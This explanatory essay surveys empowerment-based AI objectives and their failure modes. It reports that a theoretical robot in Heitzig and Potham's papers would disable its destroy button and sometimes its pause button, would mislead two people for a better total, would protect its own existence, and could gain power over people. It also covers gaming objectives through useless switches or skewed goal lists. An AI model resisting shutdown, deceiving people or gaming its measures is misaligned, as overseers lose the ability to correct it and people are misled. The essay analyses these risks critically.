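A robot that maximised empowerment would give people as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham's robot would give them fewer, because people make more mistakes when they have many options. In their model, the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β and ζ both at 2, this is about six. Going from six options to twenty would reduce how often the person got what they wanted from about 60% of the time to 28%, and would lower X from 2.1 to 1.6.

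The robot would also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, and the robot starts again if the answers disagree. If it obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.964, while asking for two gives 0.958. In the 2025 paper, the robot asks twice because the formula leaves out part of the delay. The formula in the 2026 paper includes all of it, so the robot asks once.

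Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In most cases the robot would disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if someone pressed that button. It would leave the pause button working only if it did not expect people to use it much. In one calculation, a person's power is 100 while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused. The robot then disables the pause button if it expects the person to press it more than about one time in eleven.

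This is a serious weakness, because people are most likely to pause a robot when they think something is wrong. The robot decides whether to keep the button based on its own estimate of how much it helps, and people may need to stop a robot that overestimates this.

The robot might also deceive people for their own good. In one example from the 2025 paper, two people can each push ahead or hold back. If both hold back, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one pushes ahead, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both push ahead, each has a 1/6 chance.

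When the two people predict each other correctly, one pushes ahead and the other holds back. With ζ at 2, their values of X are 1 and 1/9, so the robot's total is 1 + 9 = 10. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will push ahead, both hold back, each has an X of 9/16, and the total is about 3.6. The robot prefers a lower total, so it prefers to mislead them both. Heitzig and Potham think the better result might justify this, but suggest a penalty for false beliefs to discourage it.

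The robot might become more powerful than the people it serves, even though it isn't rewarded for its own power. If it did research and understood some findings that people could not, only it could use them. It might also withhold things that people could use to harm themselves. In one calculation, it would give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance that they would take it at any step were below about one in a million.

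Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to adopt other subgoals, such as following social norms, dividing resources fairly, avoiding irreversible changes and improving communication with people. They also expect it to protect its own existence, one of the convergent aims on Bostrom's list. To stop people from becoming too dependent on the robot, they suggest making it plan as if it might break down or turn against people at any time. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

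The 2026 paper derives similar formulas from axioms but adds no new experiments. Heitzig and Potham leave algorithms for large environments and tests with real people to later work and call on independent researchers to try to break the approach.

### Helping one person at another's expense

In the box-moving simulation by Yang and colleagues, maximising the user's empowerment often disempowered the bystander. With an assistant that could only push boxes, the bystander lost influence in 43% of layouts. The figure rose to 56% for an assistant that could also pull boxes, but fell to 31% for one that could move any box from a distance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the last assistant had more ways to help without getting in the bystander's way.

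The assistants did not know the bystander's goal and gained nothing from the bystander's loss. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another, an assistant arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and then stood in it. The simulated bystanders didn't change their behaviour in response, though real people might.

One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues note there is no agreed way to weight the two people's interests. The assistant would also need to know what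 every bystander could do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

Heitzig and Potham's objective also includes everyone, but it gives more weight to those with less power. The table compares two plans, assuming that every option is certain to work and that ξ is 1.

| Plan | User's options | Bystander's options | User's power | Sum of their power | Heitzig and Potham's total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
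| Treat both equally | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.50 |
| Favour the user | 16 | 2 | 4 bits | 5 bits | 0.56 |

An assistant that serves only its user would choose the second plan, as would one that maximises the sum. Heitzig and Potham's robot would choose the first. This answers the objection if the robot counts the bystander among the people whose power matters, but the user is still worse off. People may not want to buy an assistant that holds back for the sake of strangers, which gives companies a reason to leave strangers out of the formula.

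### What each term needs and how it could fail

The terms differ in what designers must know about human goals, what a program must calculate, and how they can fail.

| Term | What designers must know about human goals | Main calculation | A bad way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Nothing | The agent's prospects for each extra goal | Take people's options while keeping its own |
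| Penalty on others' power over the agent | Nothing | The effect of a hostile action at each step | Disable the off switch |
| Penalty on the agent's power over people | People's payoffs | The effect of its own hostile actions on people | Leave people with nothing to lose |
| Reward for people's empowerment | Nothing | How much people's actions could affect what happens | Give people useless switches |
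| Reward for people's ability to reach goals | Their possible goals, and how they would pursue them | Each person's chance of reaching each goal | Mislead people or use a convenient list of goals |

Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't need to know what anyone wants, which is hard to infer and may change. But X depends heavily on the robot's list of possible goals. Suppose the list contains twenty goals that differ only in which mug a person drinks tea from, and one goal of leaving the house. A robot that locked people in with plenty of tea would give them an X of 20, while one that let them out without tea would give them an X of 1.

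Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can be distorted in this way, by accident or through manipulation. They consider doing without a separate list and instead treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But the result would then depend on how finely the robot's model describes the world, so a model that distinguishes twenty mugs would have the same fault.

The robot's model of people could also overestimate how well they can use what the robot provides, and the robot would then overestimate how much it is helping. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a robot could game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that either empowerment or the ability to reach goals is a safe objective by itself.

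Because a trained system may not pursue what its reward function describes, it makes sense to check how people fare once it is in use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a score that compares how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often they would do so by chance:

d = P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

where P is people's actual success rate and q is the rate expected by chance. Suppose there are four equally likely goals and every outcome satisfies exactly one of them, so that q is 25%. If people succeed 90% of the time, the score is 1.37 bits. If their success rate falls to 50%, the score drops to 0.21 bits, and at 25% it is 0. Below that it rises again, reaching 0.42 bits if nobody ever gets what they want, so anyone who uses the score must also check that people are doing better than chance.

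The score requires records of what people were trying to do as well as what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using it only to monitor a system, because rewarding a system for a high score would give it an incentive to corrupt the measurement.
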